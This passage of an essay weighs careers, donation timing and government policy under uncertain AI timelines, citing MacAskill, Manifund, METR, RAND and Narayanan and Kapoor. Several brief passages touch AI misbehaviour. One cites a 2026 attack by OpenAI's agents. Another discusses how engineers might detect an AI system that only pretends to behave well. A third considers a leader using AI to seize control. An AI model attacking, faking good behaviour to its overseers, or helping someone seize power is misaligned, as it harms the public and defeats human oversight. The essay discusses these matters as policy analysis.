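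Both sides also have to consider who would take the job instead. If the next candidate is almost as good, a safety researcher adds little to the company's safety work by joining, and a salesperson adds little to its growth. The main loss may then be the work they would have done elsewhere. Carlsmith has an unusual background for an unusual job, so his case for joining is stronger than most people's would be. His case does little to support taking an ordinary product job in the hope of gaining influence later.

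He also took precautions that other recruits could copy. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he could publish his views on AI without its approval, except when writing about his work there. He says that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also intends to keep talking to people with different views. These steps reduce the risk that the company will change his mind for bad reasons, but he would be the one to judge whether it had.

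### Objections to the advice

This advice suits only some people. Karnofsky noted that most of the jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that most require people to form their own views rather than follow instructions. Someone who can't move abroad or afford to spend months applying may have no realistic chance of getting one. Todd's longer list of roles helps, but it doesn't remove these obstacles. 80,000 Hours says that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

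AI might also take over the recommended jobs. Todd replies that partly automating a job often makes the people who do it more valuable. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches because each was cheaper to run, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only when customers began to bank on their phones. Todd expects something similar in AI research, where the tasks that still need people become more important as AI does the rest. On SuperDataScience he advised people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear.

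The rise may be much shorter this time. In an example from Todd, AI can do 0.5% of a job in the first year, and that share grows eightfold each year, to 4% in the second, 32% in the third and practically everything in the fourth. A student who began a four-year degree in the first year would graduate just as the job disappeared. People who can learn quickly and are willing to change direction would cope better, which is another reason to prefer short training to long.

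Someone who specialises in AI because they expect it soon also risks being wrong. How much they lose depends on what they gave up and what they learned. An accountant who spends three years at an AI safety organisation can return to accounting, but someone who leaves medical school to study one company's models may have little to fall back on if progress stalls. Todd recommends having a safe fallback as well as a preferred plan.

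People who believe that everything depends on the next few years may also work themselves to exhaustion. Karnofsky warned in 2023 against the attitude that this is "time to be a hero", and advised people to work intensely but sustainably. Suppose somebody increases their output by half but burns out and stops after two years. They produce three years' worth of normal output, while a colleague at a normal pace produces four in a four-year window and twelve in a twelve-year one. Even in the four-year window, the faster worker produces more only if they can keep up the pace for more than two years and eight months.

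### Choices that work under all three timelines

| Choice | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| An experienced person takes a useful AI job now | Good | Good | Good, if their skills transfer |
| A newcomer trains for a few months while applying | Good | Good | Good, if they learn general skills |
| Someone builds a general skill in another field and stays ready to switch | Useful only if an opening comes soon | Good | Good |
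| A student takes a six-year doctorate before trying to help | Probably too late | Risky | Good |
| Someone rushes into an AI job that suits them badly | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The first two choices hold up best, but the second depends on being able to get a job. For people who can't, building a general skill is a good option, as long as they maintain the savings and contacts they would need to move.

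Students can start helping while they finish a degree by taking a short course, doing a project in the holidays and applying for fellowships. They can also decide in advance what kind of offer would justify leaving early, preferably after asking the university whether they could come back.

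## Should donors spend now or save for later?

A donor who waits can invest the money and may have more to give later, whereas a researcher who waits ten years to start loses ten years of work. Investing now in order to give more later is called patient philanthropy, and the economist Philip Trammell developed the best-known case for it at Oxford around 2020.

### Trammell's case for patience

Trammell starts from the fact that most people would rather have money soon. Borrowers pay interest partly because they are impatient, so a donor who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today can profit by lending to them. In a standard economic model, the interest rate is

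*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

where *δ* is how much people discount later welfare merely because it is later, *g* is the growth rate of their consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. If *δ* is 2%, *η* is 1.5 and *g* is 2%, the interest rate is 5%. Three points of that only make up for the fact that a dollar does less for richer people. A donor whose own *δ* is zero gains from the other two. After 50 years, the invested money would do about 2.6 times as much good as it would today.

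While a donor waits, trustees may lose interest in the donor's aims, or a government may confiscate the fund. A 1% annual chance of losing the money in one of these ways lowers the 2.6 to 1.6. The opportunity to help may also disappear, because others solve the problem or it becomes too late to solve. If the chance of that is another 2% a year, the figure falls to 0.58, which favors giving now. The case for waiting therefore depends on small annual risks that nobody can estimate well.

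When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young craftsmen while the funds grew for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds together held more than $6 million, but the apprenticeships he had wanted to support had largely disappeared.

Trammell also argues that a patient donor has a reason to save nearly everything at first if most other donors are impatient, because those donors already spend more on the present than the patient donor would choose.

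### When the decisive years lie ahead

Donors who believe this century is pivotal have reasons both to give now and to wait. Misaligned AI could end their opportunities to do good, which favors giving now. But the decisive years may not begin until 2040, and money given away in 2026 won't be available then. The belief also implies that some investments will do extremely well, since companies that can automate most work would be worth a great deal, and this favors waiting.

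Suppose savings grow to 2.5 times their value in five years, but there is a 30% chance that the money will then come too late to do any good. If it is not too late, each dollar does 60% as much good as it would today. Saving is then expected to do 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.05 times as much good as giving now. If the chance of being too late is 40%, this falls to 0.9. Someone with timelines as broad as Ord's has no single date to save for, which is a reason to spread donations over time.

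AI may also make some problems cheaper to solve. The economist Cowen (2024) gives the example of a problem that costs $10 billion to fix today but might cost $5 billion in ten years. He concludes that philanthropists should work out which problems are irreversible. Most believers in a pivotal century would rank losing control to misaligned AI first among these.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

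MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued for saving in a July 2026 podcast, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because the market does not seem to have priced it in. They also think large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, rather than treat AGI as a deadline and spend it beforehand.

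Their reason is that money could then buy much more. A charity today can grow only as fast as it can find good staff, but one that could use AI in place of people would not have this limit. Donors could pay for AI systems to speed up research on biological defence, information security, interpretability (the study of how AI systems work internally) and neglected parts of philosophy. Prices would also change, and MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions. Some problems might not arise until then, such as a small elite keeping superintelligent medical and financial advice to itself.

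With a tenfold return, saving is better as long as a dollar later does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar now. With a hundredfold return, that threshold falls to a hundredth. But these returns are far from certain. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and about $1.5 trillion in November, nearly four times as much. A further tenfold rise would make it worth $15 trillion, roughly half of what the US economy produces in a year.

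MacAskill and Davidson discuss several weaknesses in their argument. New donors may crowd out old ones, a richer world may offer worse opportunities, and the donor's values may drift. MacAskill also worries that people may learn to run large-scale philanthropy only through successive real-world attempts, which AI thinking could not speed up. In that case, a donor who reached the intelligence explosion with a fortune but no experience would probably waste much of the money.

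### The case against waiting

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, reports this estimate and proposes 30 to 50% instead. For a donor with a $10 billion budget, that is $3 billion to $5 billion rather than $500 million.

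Manifund argues in part that organisations need time to find out what works and earn people's trust, and that their funders need time to evaluate early grants before making larger ones. MacAskill's worry about learning supports this. He also thinks the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial point. Manifund replies that ordinary grants do much the same, because they create organisations that can use larger sums later. Both sides want to build capacity, but they disagree about how much money it takes.

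MacAskill estimated that opportunities worth funding now could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks donors can find many more such opportunities, and points to the $20 billion it expected people to spend on the 2026 US elections. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it is not a neutral adviser. The election figure shows that campaigns can spend large sums, but it doesn't show that another billion would produce wiser leaders.

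Manifund also objects to waiting until AI is more capable and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment. Manifund thinks this sounds like letting AI take over, and would rather spend while people still have power.

Mowshowitz was much harsher, calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on the reply. He argued that by the time the investments paid off, humanity would either be dead or have lost, or be winning and have plenty of money, and the best opportunities to affect the outcome would be gone. He accepted that donors could hedge across different futures, but warned that investing in AI might speed up the danger. This effect is probably small for someone who buys existing shares, since the company doesn't receive the money, although a higher share price makes it easier for the company to raise more.

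Mowshowitz's list leaves out the case that matters most to MacAskill, in which humanity survives but has not yet settled what kind of future to build. Carol N (2026), who wrote Manifund's reply, thinks this explains much of the disagreement. She says MacAskill expects futures with human survival to vary so much in value that aiming for the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. Donors who want to prevent an AI takeover have to spend before it could happen, while those who want to influence how people share power and resources afterwards may do better to wait.

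Even then, some preparations can't wait because they take years. Another commenter mentioned growing crops under simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories, which would be most useful if the transition to AGI raised the risk of war or a pandemic.

### What other donors' money does to yours

Manifund's other main argument is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than anyone's investments. Many people with fortunes in AI companies have promised to give but have not been able to sell their shares. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year would provide half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will have grown tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion will be added to $1 trillion a year from others.

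Manifund measures impact by the donor's share of the total, which falls from 50% to about 1%. Another common approach assumes that value follows the natural logarithm of total funding, so that every doubling is worth the same. If others give *F* and the donor adds *x*, the gift is worth ln(*F* + *x*) − ln *F*, or ln(1 + *x*/*F*). Adding $1 billion to $1 billion now is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, and adding $10 billion to $1 trillion later is worth ln 1.01, or about 0.01. Under this assumption, giving now does about 70 times as much good with a tenth of the money.

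When a gift *x* is small compared with the total *F*, its value is close to *x*/*F*. Other things being equal, saving is therefore better only if the donor's investments grow faster than other people's giving. In Manifund's example, the investments grow 10-fold and the giving grows 1,000-fold. Trammell told patient donors to save because others were spending too early. If others will spend a great deal later, the same reasoning favors giving now.

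A donor can also give part of the money now and save the rest. Suppose doubling the funding later would be worth *k* times as much as doubling it now. If the donor gives a share *s* of the $1 billion now, the total value is ln(1 + *s*) + *k* ln(1,000 + 10(1 − *s*)), with funding in billions of dollars. This is highest when *s* = (101 − *k*)/(1 + *k*), as long as the result is between 0 and 1.

| How much more a doubling is worth later (*k*) | Best share to give now |
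|---|---|
| 50 times or less | 100% |
| 67 times | 50% |
| 77 times | 31% |
| 96 times | 5% |
| 101 times or more | 0% |

Neither side reached its figure this way. But people can only guess at *k*, and in this model a small increase, from about 70 to 96, would move a donor from Manifund's range to MacAskill's 5%.

The model's result also depends on which funding one counts. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025, so $1 trillion a year would be enormous, and most of it would probably go to causes other than AI. If only $10 billion a year went to the donor's cause, adding another $10 billion would again be worth ln 2, the same as giving now. The crowding argument is therefore strong for causes that newly rich donors favour, but weak for causes they are likely to avoid, such as campaigns to halt the industry that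 made them rich.

### Kaufman's $200,000

Jeff Kaufman, who leads a group that looks for new pathogens, applied similar reasoning to his own giving in December 2025. He normally gives half his income, but he considered drawing on his savings as well because Anthropic's staff might soon have billions to donate, with much of that money going to causes he supports.

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) imagines that other people will give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000 to give. If he splits it evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. Moving the $100,000 forward therefore raises this year's funding by 9% and lowers next year's by 1%. If value is modelled as the natural logarithm of funding,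 this adds 0.087 to this year's value and subtracts 0.010 from next year's.

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that its staff might be unable to sell their shares for a long time, and that they might prefer other causes. If the wave never comes and other donors give $1 million again next year, moving the $100,000 forward to this year loses 0.095 instead of 0.010. But giving everything now is still better on average if the chance of the wave is above roughly 10%, ignoring interest.

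One sceptical reader guessed that there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never sell shares to the public, and another was about 95% sure that the AI industry was in a bubble. A prediction market's median estimate for the date of the sale was June 2027. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at about five times the valuation Kaufman had mentioned, though most of the money for charity has not yet arrived.

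### How much money is coming?

OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, now has a foundation with more assets than any other US charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's latest tax filing. The table lists this fortune alongside those from Anthropic.

| Source | Value on paper | Spending so far, or when it can begin |
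|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Gave about $41 million in 2025 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | No timetable |
| Pledges by Anthropic's staff, with the company's matching shares | About $70 billion on the same date | Many staff must keep most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Pledges by Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion at the price of the November share sale | Founders may have to keep many of their shares until November 2027 |

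Most of these sums are in shares, so their value can change quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth at $37.8 billion in March 2026. By October it was nearly $80 billion, according to Sataua's (2026) *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Anthropic's shares then fell from $97.17 to $87.64 in the two trading days after their debut.

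The OpenAI Foundation's giving has sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. That $1 billion is only 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets a year (Fortune, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but if it were, it would have to pay out over $8 billion a year.

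Anthropic gave its fund 5% of the company's shares. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The fund won't use those shares for lobbying or political giving, so it can't follow Manifund's suggestion about elections. It will also have the most money if AI does well commercially, when many other AI donors will be rich too.

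Staff have a strong incentive to pledge shares, because Anthropic matches pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. But they may put the shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities. Donors get the tax deduction as soon as they put money in, and there is no legal deadline for paying it out.

### What limits good spending

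Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* quotes her calculation that $50 billion a year would cover the budgets of 100 organisations the size of GiveWell. She thinks the world has far too few great organisations to absorb that much money. Asterisk magazine's editors agree in *What should we do about all this AI money?* and add that the technology industry has a mixed record with windfalls.

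Others are more optimistic. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series from the Center for Global Development, a think tank on global poverty, includes a post titled "We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively" and another that proposes developing and distributing as many new vaccines for poor countries as possible. Both views could be right, because some causes can use more money well than others. A vaccine programme can buy more doses and pay more health workers, while an AI safety group may need a kind of researcher that money can't quickly produce.

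Even giving cash away takes preparation. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money straight to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones, so it raised money this year to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each. Pollard (2026) describes this in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* and quotes Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The funder Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster because it expects more money from others, and in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion.

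Donors' lack of time can slow their giving. David Callahan, who edits a publication about philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people give little at first because they are busy and it takes time to work out what to fund. People working in AI who believe the next two years are decisive may be the busiest. AI could help them assess projects, but a new charity would still have no track record for them to judge.

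### Why the size of the donor matters

Suppose the best projects available now do 10 units of good per dollar but can use only $500 million, the next best do 2 units per dollar, and a dollar saved for later will do 5. Someone with $5,000 should give it all now, because the best projects can still use it. If nobody else is funding those projects, someone with $5 billion should give them $500 million and save the rest. Two donors with the same beliefs about AI can therefore both be right to do different things. Forethought likewise says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

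New projects would change the large donor's plan in this example. If $100 million of grants this year created organisations that could spend another $1 billion at 10 units per dollar, the donor should start with those grants and save less for later. Manifund is betting that such grants exist. Whether they do matters more for donors with larger fortunes.

Some recipients also find small donors' money easier to accept. METR, for example, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, so it can't rely on the founders' new fortunes. US law also caps what one person may give directly to a candidate for Congress, so a thousand modest donors can together give a candidate more than one billionaire can. But small donors rarely have time to investigate a project thoroughly, and an early grant that starts a harmful project is worse than no grant. Donors who can't judge projects themselves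 could give through someone with a good record of doing so.

A large donor who saves can still act now to keep the money for its purpose. The pledges made by Anthropic's founders are "voluntary, revocable", according to the company's filing, so the founders could withdraw them if their values change while they wait. MacAskill and Davidson discuss irrevocably handing control of the money to an independent foundation with a constitution. The foundation could hold the shares for years, and the founders could not take back control. They also couldn't correct a badly written constitution, so they would need to let the trustees revise the spending plan as they learn more about AI.

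## What should governments and companies do before they are sure?

A government that misjudges when transformative AI will arrive could leave a whole country unprepared, or burden an industry with rules against dangers that never appear, while a donor who makes the same mistake wastes some money. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider how officials and companies should decide while they still don't know. The researchers work at RAND, where Lempert developed his methods for deep uncertainty. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

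They don't think anyone can wait for the experts to agree. In the large survey of AI researchers they rely on, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task is 2047, but for the full automation of labour it is 2116. Changing the wording of a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Even people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

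### Preparing too little and preparing too much

A common argument is that governments should plan for early arrival because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the only apparent loss is that the government paid early for experts, testing and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

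Sarma and colleagues describe several drawbacks of preparing early. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Compliance costs hurt start-ups more than large companies, and barriers to open-source development could leave a few frontier developers with most of the power. Badly designed rules could also stop people from using AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. The argument for preparing early also sets no clear limit on precautions, since an official can defend almost any of them by mentioning a catastrophe it might prevent.

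Officials can partly meet that last objection by comparing the cost of each extra measure with its benefit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives early, and that early arrival would bring some risk of a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the first $1 billion of preparation cuts that risk by 1 percentage point, it saves 0.2 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion, on average. If a later $1 billion cuts the risk by only 0.01 points, it saves $200 million and isn't worth spending. But officials can only guess how much each measure would cut the risk, and some rules might increase it.

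### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with policies that do reasonably well on any timeline, which has much the same aim as minimax regret. For governments, these policies include hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking their abilities, and creating forums for international coordination. For companies, they include safety research and tests that remain useful whichever abilities emerge first. *Radical Optionality*, a similar proposal on the website of the institute LawAI, also recommends that governments build their capacity and keep their options open.

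Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Imposing strict safety requirements soon makes sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is further off. Officials who choose either should say which timeline they are assuming and arrange to check it. Sarma and colleagues also match each kind of policy to the evidence that should set its timing.

| Kind of policy | When to act |
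|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI systems show dangerous abilities, even if nobody has released them |
| Research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts |
| Help for workers | When job losses or changes in wages and productivity appear |

Governments can wait for evidence before they pay out more unemployment insurance, but passing the necessary laws and building retraining programmes takes years. If they start only when people lose their jobs, the help will come too late.

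Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations might not be ready by then, and conclude that governments should start immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

### Two triggers and the evidence of late 2026

Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to set triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, they say anyone who assumes a long timeline should reconsider if AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They wrote this in early 2026, and by November both events looked much closer.

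The best-known measure of progress on software is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about five and a half months, around May 2027.

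Whether that would meet the trigger is debatable, because Sarma and colleagues don't say how often the AI has to succeed. A model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will probably complete some 80-hour ones, so one could argue that AI has already met the trigger. But a manager would be unlikely to say that a system can complete projects on its own if it fails half of them.

Real projects also involve more judgement than METR's checkable tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a separate test in which models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are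 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. If the companies' figures are the right ones to use, multiweek projects are much further away. Even then, a 33-fold gap would close in five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's rate, though Naam finds that progress inside OpenAI has been slower.

Anthropic has published the closest figure for the automation of research. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is about half of the trigger's 50%, but the trigger concerns AI research in general, while the estimate covers one company and uses ratings from that company's own models. A person can also lead a project in which AI does nearly all the work, so the share that AI has substantially automated may be well above 26%. If the trigger counted code, AI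 would appear to have passed it months ago, since The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that much higher figure in June.

The same ambiguity affects a proposal in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They suggested agreeing in advance that the intelligence explosion begins when, for example, AI has automated 50% of machine learning researchers' labour. They feared that without an agreed point, each advance would look too modest to require a response.

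### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic has already had a dispute of this kind over one of its own thresholds. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in a private version of the document, where it said the true figure was plausibly above 2. METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

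Better measurement would help. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. By November, METR had spent 11 weeks studying the company and interviewed about 15 employees, but its estimate was still very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.

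Because the range is so wide, a company has to decide in advance how sure it must be to respond. On these figures, a company that responds only when the whole range is above 2 would do nothing, while one that responds when any part of it is above 2 would act. The choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a real crossing would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the company should respond once the chance of a crossing exceeds 10%. It could therefore set a lower bar for calling in outside experts than for stopping work on a model.

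Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off automatic responses. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also find it hard to choose thresholds in advance and argue about what they mean when the time comes. These are good reasons not to let a benchmark score shut down an industry. But an official who only has to reassess can do so and carry on as before. A better rule might require the government to publish its reassessment within, say, 60 days.

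### Problems that can wait for better AI

Some people would prepare only for misaligned AI. They argue that if AI systems more intelligent than people are misaligned, nothing else will matter, and if they are aligned, they can solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to later AI. But they would work on a problem now if it will become serious before AI can help with it, or if a chance to deal with it will disappear before then.

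Drug discovery passes this test. If AI soon becomes much faster at finding drugs, people who search by hand today will make a difference only until then, because AI will go on to find far more than they did. Leaving the search to AI loses little if the wait is 3 years, but if it turns out to be 30, many patients will die who could have had a treatment.

Governments have to limit the power AI could give a leader before anyone tries to seize control, while almost everyone still has reason to agree to the limits. A leader could use AI of only moderate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Nobody could then use a more capable AI to restore the balance, because the leader would control that too.

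Rival countries have a similar reason to make a deal early. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and taking everything. It should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources, because the first 20% would be worth far more to it than the last. But once the race is over, the winner has no reason to share.

A weakness of the test is that people have to predict the order in which problems and solutions will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse deal with this partly by recommending laws that take effect only if the danger appears. For example, countries could agree now on limits on claiming resources in space that would apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Such a law does little harm if the space economy never grows that large, and countries may accept it more readily while the question seems remote.

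### A convention arranged in advance

In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, which proposes a plan for when the intelligence explosion begins. Governments would agree on benchmarks for its start, and a panel of leading experts would decide when AI had reached it. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel made that decision, and to hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

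Unlike the proposals to limit the pace of AI, this one requires only one short pause. MacAskill expects that politicians and the public would respond more readily to a declared starting point than to gradual acceleration. They would also know more by then and have better AI to help them think. The United States could pause without losing its lead if it was well over a month ahead, and it might gain from pausing, because rivals that had a say would have less reason to steal its technology or attack first.

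One month is very short, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that treaties can take years to negotiate and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. MacAskill answers that people would do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do before a constitutional convention. The plan is therefore much more useful if governments start on the treaties now.

The panel would be under great pressure too. It could declare an intelligence explosion that wasn't happening, or wait until one company was too powerful to restrain. In autumn 2026 it would have had to interpret an estimate of between 1.1 and 2.9, with companies and investors watching. It would need the legal right to see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

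### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind most of these plans. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread much as electricity and other earlier technologies did. They say companies have to build products and reorganise their work before a new ability has much economic effect, and they expect people to keep control of important decisions.

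Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early. If a system only pretended to behave well, they think engineers could find ways to detect this, partly by examining its inner workings.

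The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents is evidence against relying on such caution, though it doesn't show that AI could take over. But the comparison with the asteroid works only if researchers can finish measuring before anyone builds the dangerous system.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can settle the disagreement with probabilities, because nobody has evidence about AI catastrophes comparable to an insurer's accident records. Compromise is difficult too, because a defence against one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws.

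The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) favours resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. It recommends using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids before attackers do. It also calls on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders better, which would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI.

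The same essay calls a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, places the burden on companies rather than on those who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Measures with more of these features need a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and licences for every powerful model much more drastic. They also doubt that restrictions would last. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best.

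However, those months are becoming more valuable. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a delay of that length limits attackers to models with half the time horizon of the newest ones while defenders repair their systems. Resilience and a short delay can therefore support each other, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early access for defenders can help. Resilience helps less against a disaster from which nobody can recover, which is what believers in a pivotal century fear most.

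Despite this disagreement, much of Narayanan and Kapoor's list matches that of Sarma and colleagues. Both include technical expertise in government, research on AI's risks, international cooperation, and ways to notice new dangers early. Narayanan and Kapoor add legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report accidents, which many believers in a pivotal century would welcome. The two lists differ most over freely available models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support them but admit that such models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They also tell governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Like anyone else's, their advice needs a trigger for that change, but they don't name one.

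They also have an explanation for why governments neglect measures that so many people support. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to cooperate for years, and the US government is bad at this. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more quickly.

### What governments have done so far

In September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

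Auditing is on, or nearly on, both lists of sensible measures, since it should be useful on any timeline and a voluntary audit is mild by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards. How much it achieves will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. Anthropic, for example, said it redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers. Governments could reduce this problem by letting auditors share such evidence with a public agency in confidence.

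In the European Union, by contrast, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images, which had already harmed people. Narayanan and Kapoor might see some sense in the delay, since they think it is a mistake to label whole fields such as hiring or insurance as high-risk when the tasks within them vary so much. For people who believe this century is pivotal, the delay matters less than it may seem, because the duties mainly concern particular uses of AI rather than the race to build superintelligence.

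All of these deadlines are fixed dates that don't depend on what AI can do. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI could replace a company's whole research staff during 2027, that could happen before the first of the postponed European duties applies. The American auditors would have been working for less than a year, and they would need to know in advance which findings should make a company stop.

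## How did religious and revolutionary movements that thought their time decisive fare?

Many people have believed that history was reaching its turning point and that they had little time to act. Some ruled a city or a country, while others had only sermons and newspapers. The four movements described here were all wrong about what was coming. Four cases are too few to show how often such beliefs do harm, but they can show how the harm happened and whether anyone could undo it.

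### The kingdom of Münster

Anabaptists were radical Protestants who baptised adults because they thought people should choose their faith for themselves. In 1529 Catholic and Lutheran leaders in the Holy Roman Empire agreed to punish Anabaptist teaching with death. In 1534 many Anabaptists in the German city of Münster believed that Christ would return at Easter and begin a thousand-year reign. Jan Matthijs, a Dutch baker they regarded as a prophet, had named the date.

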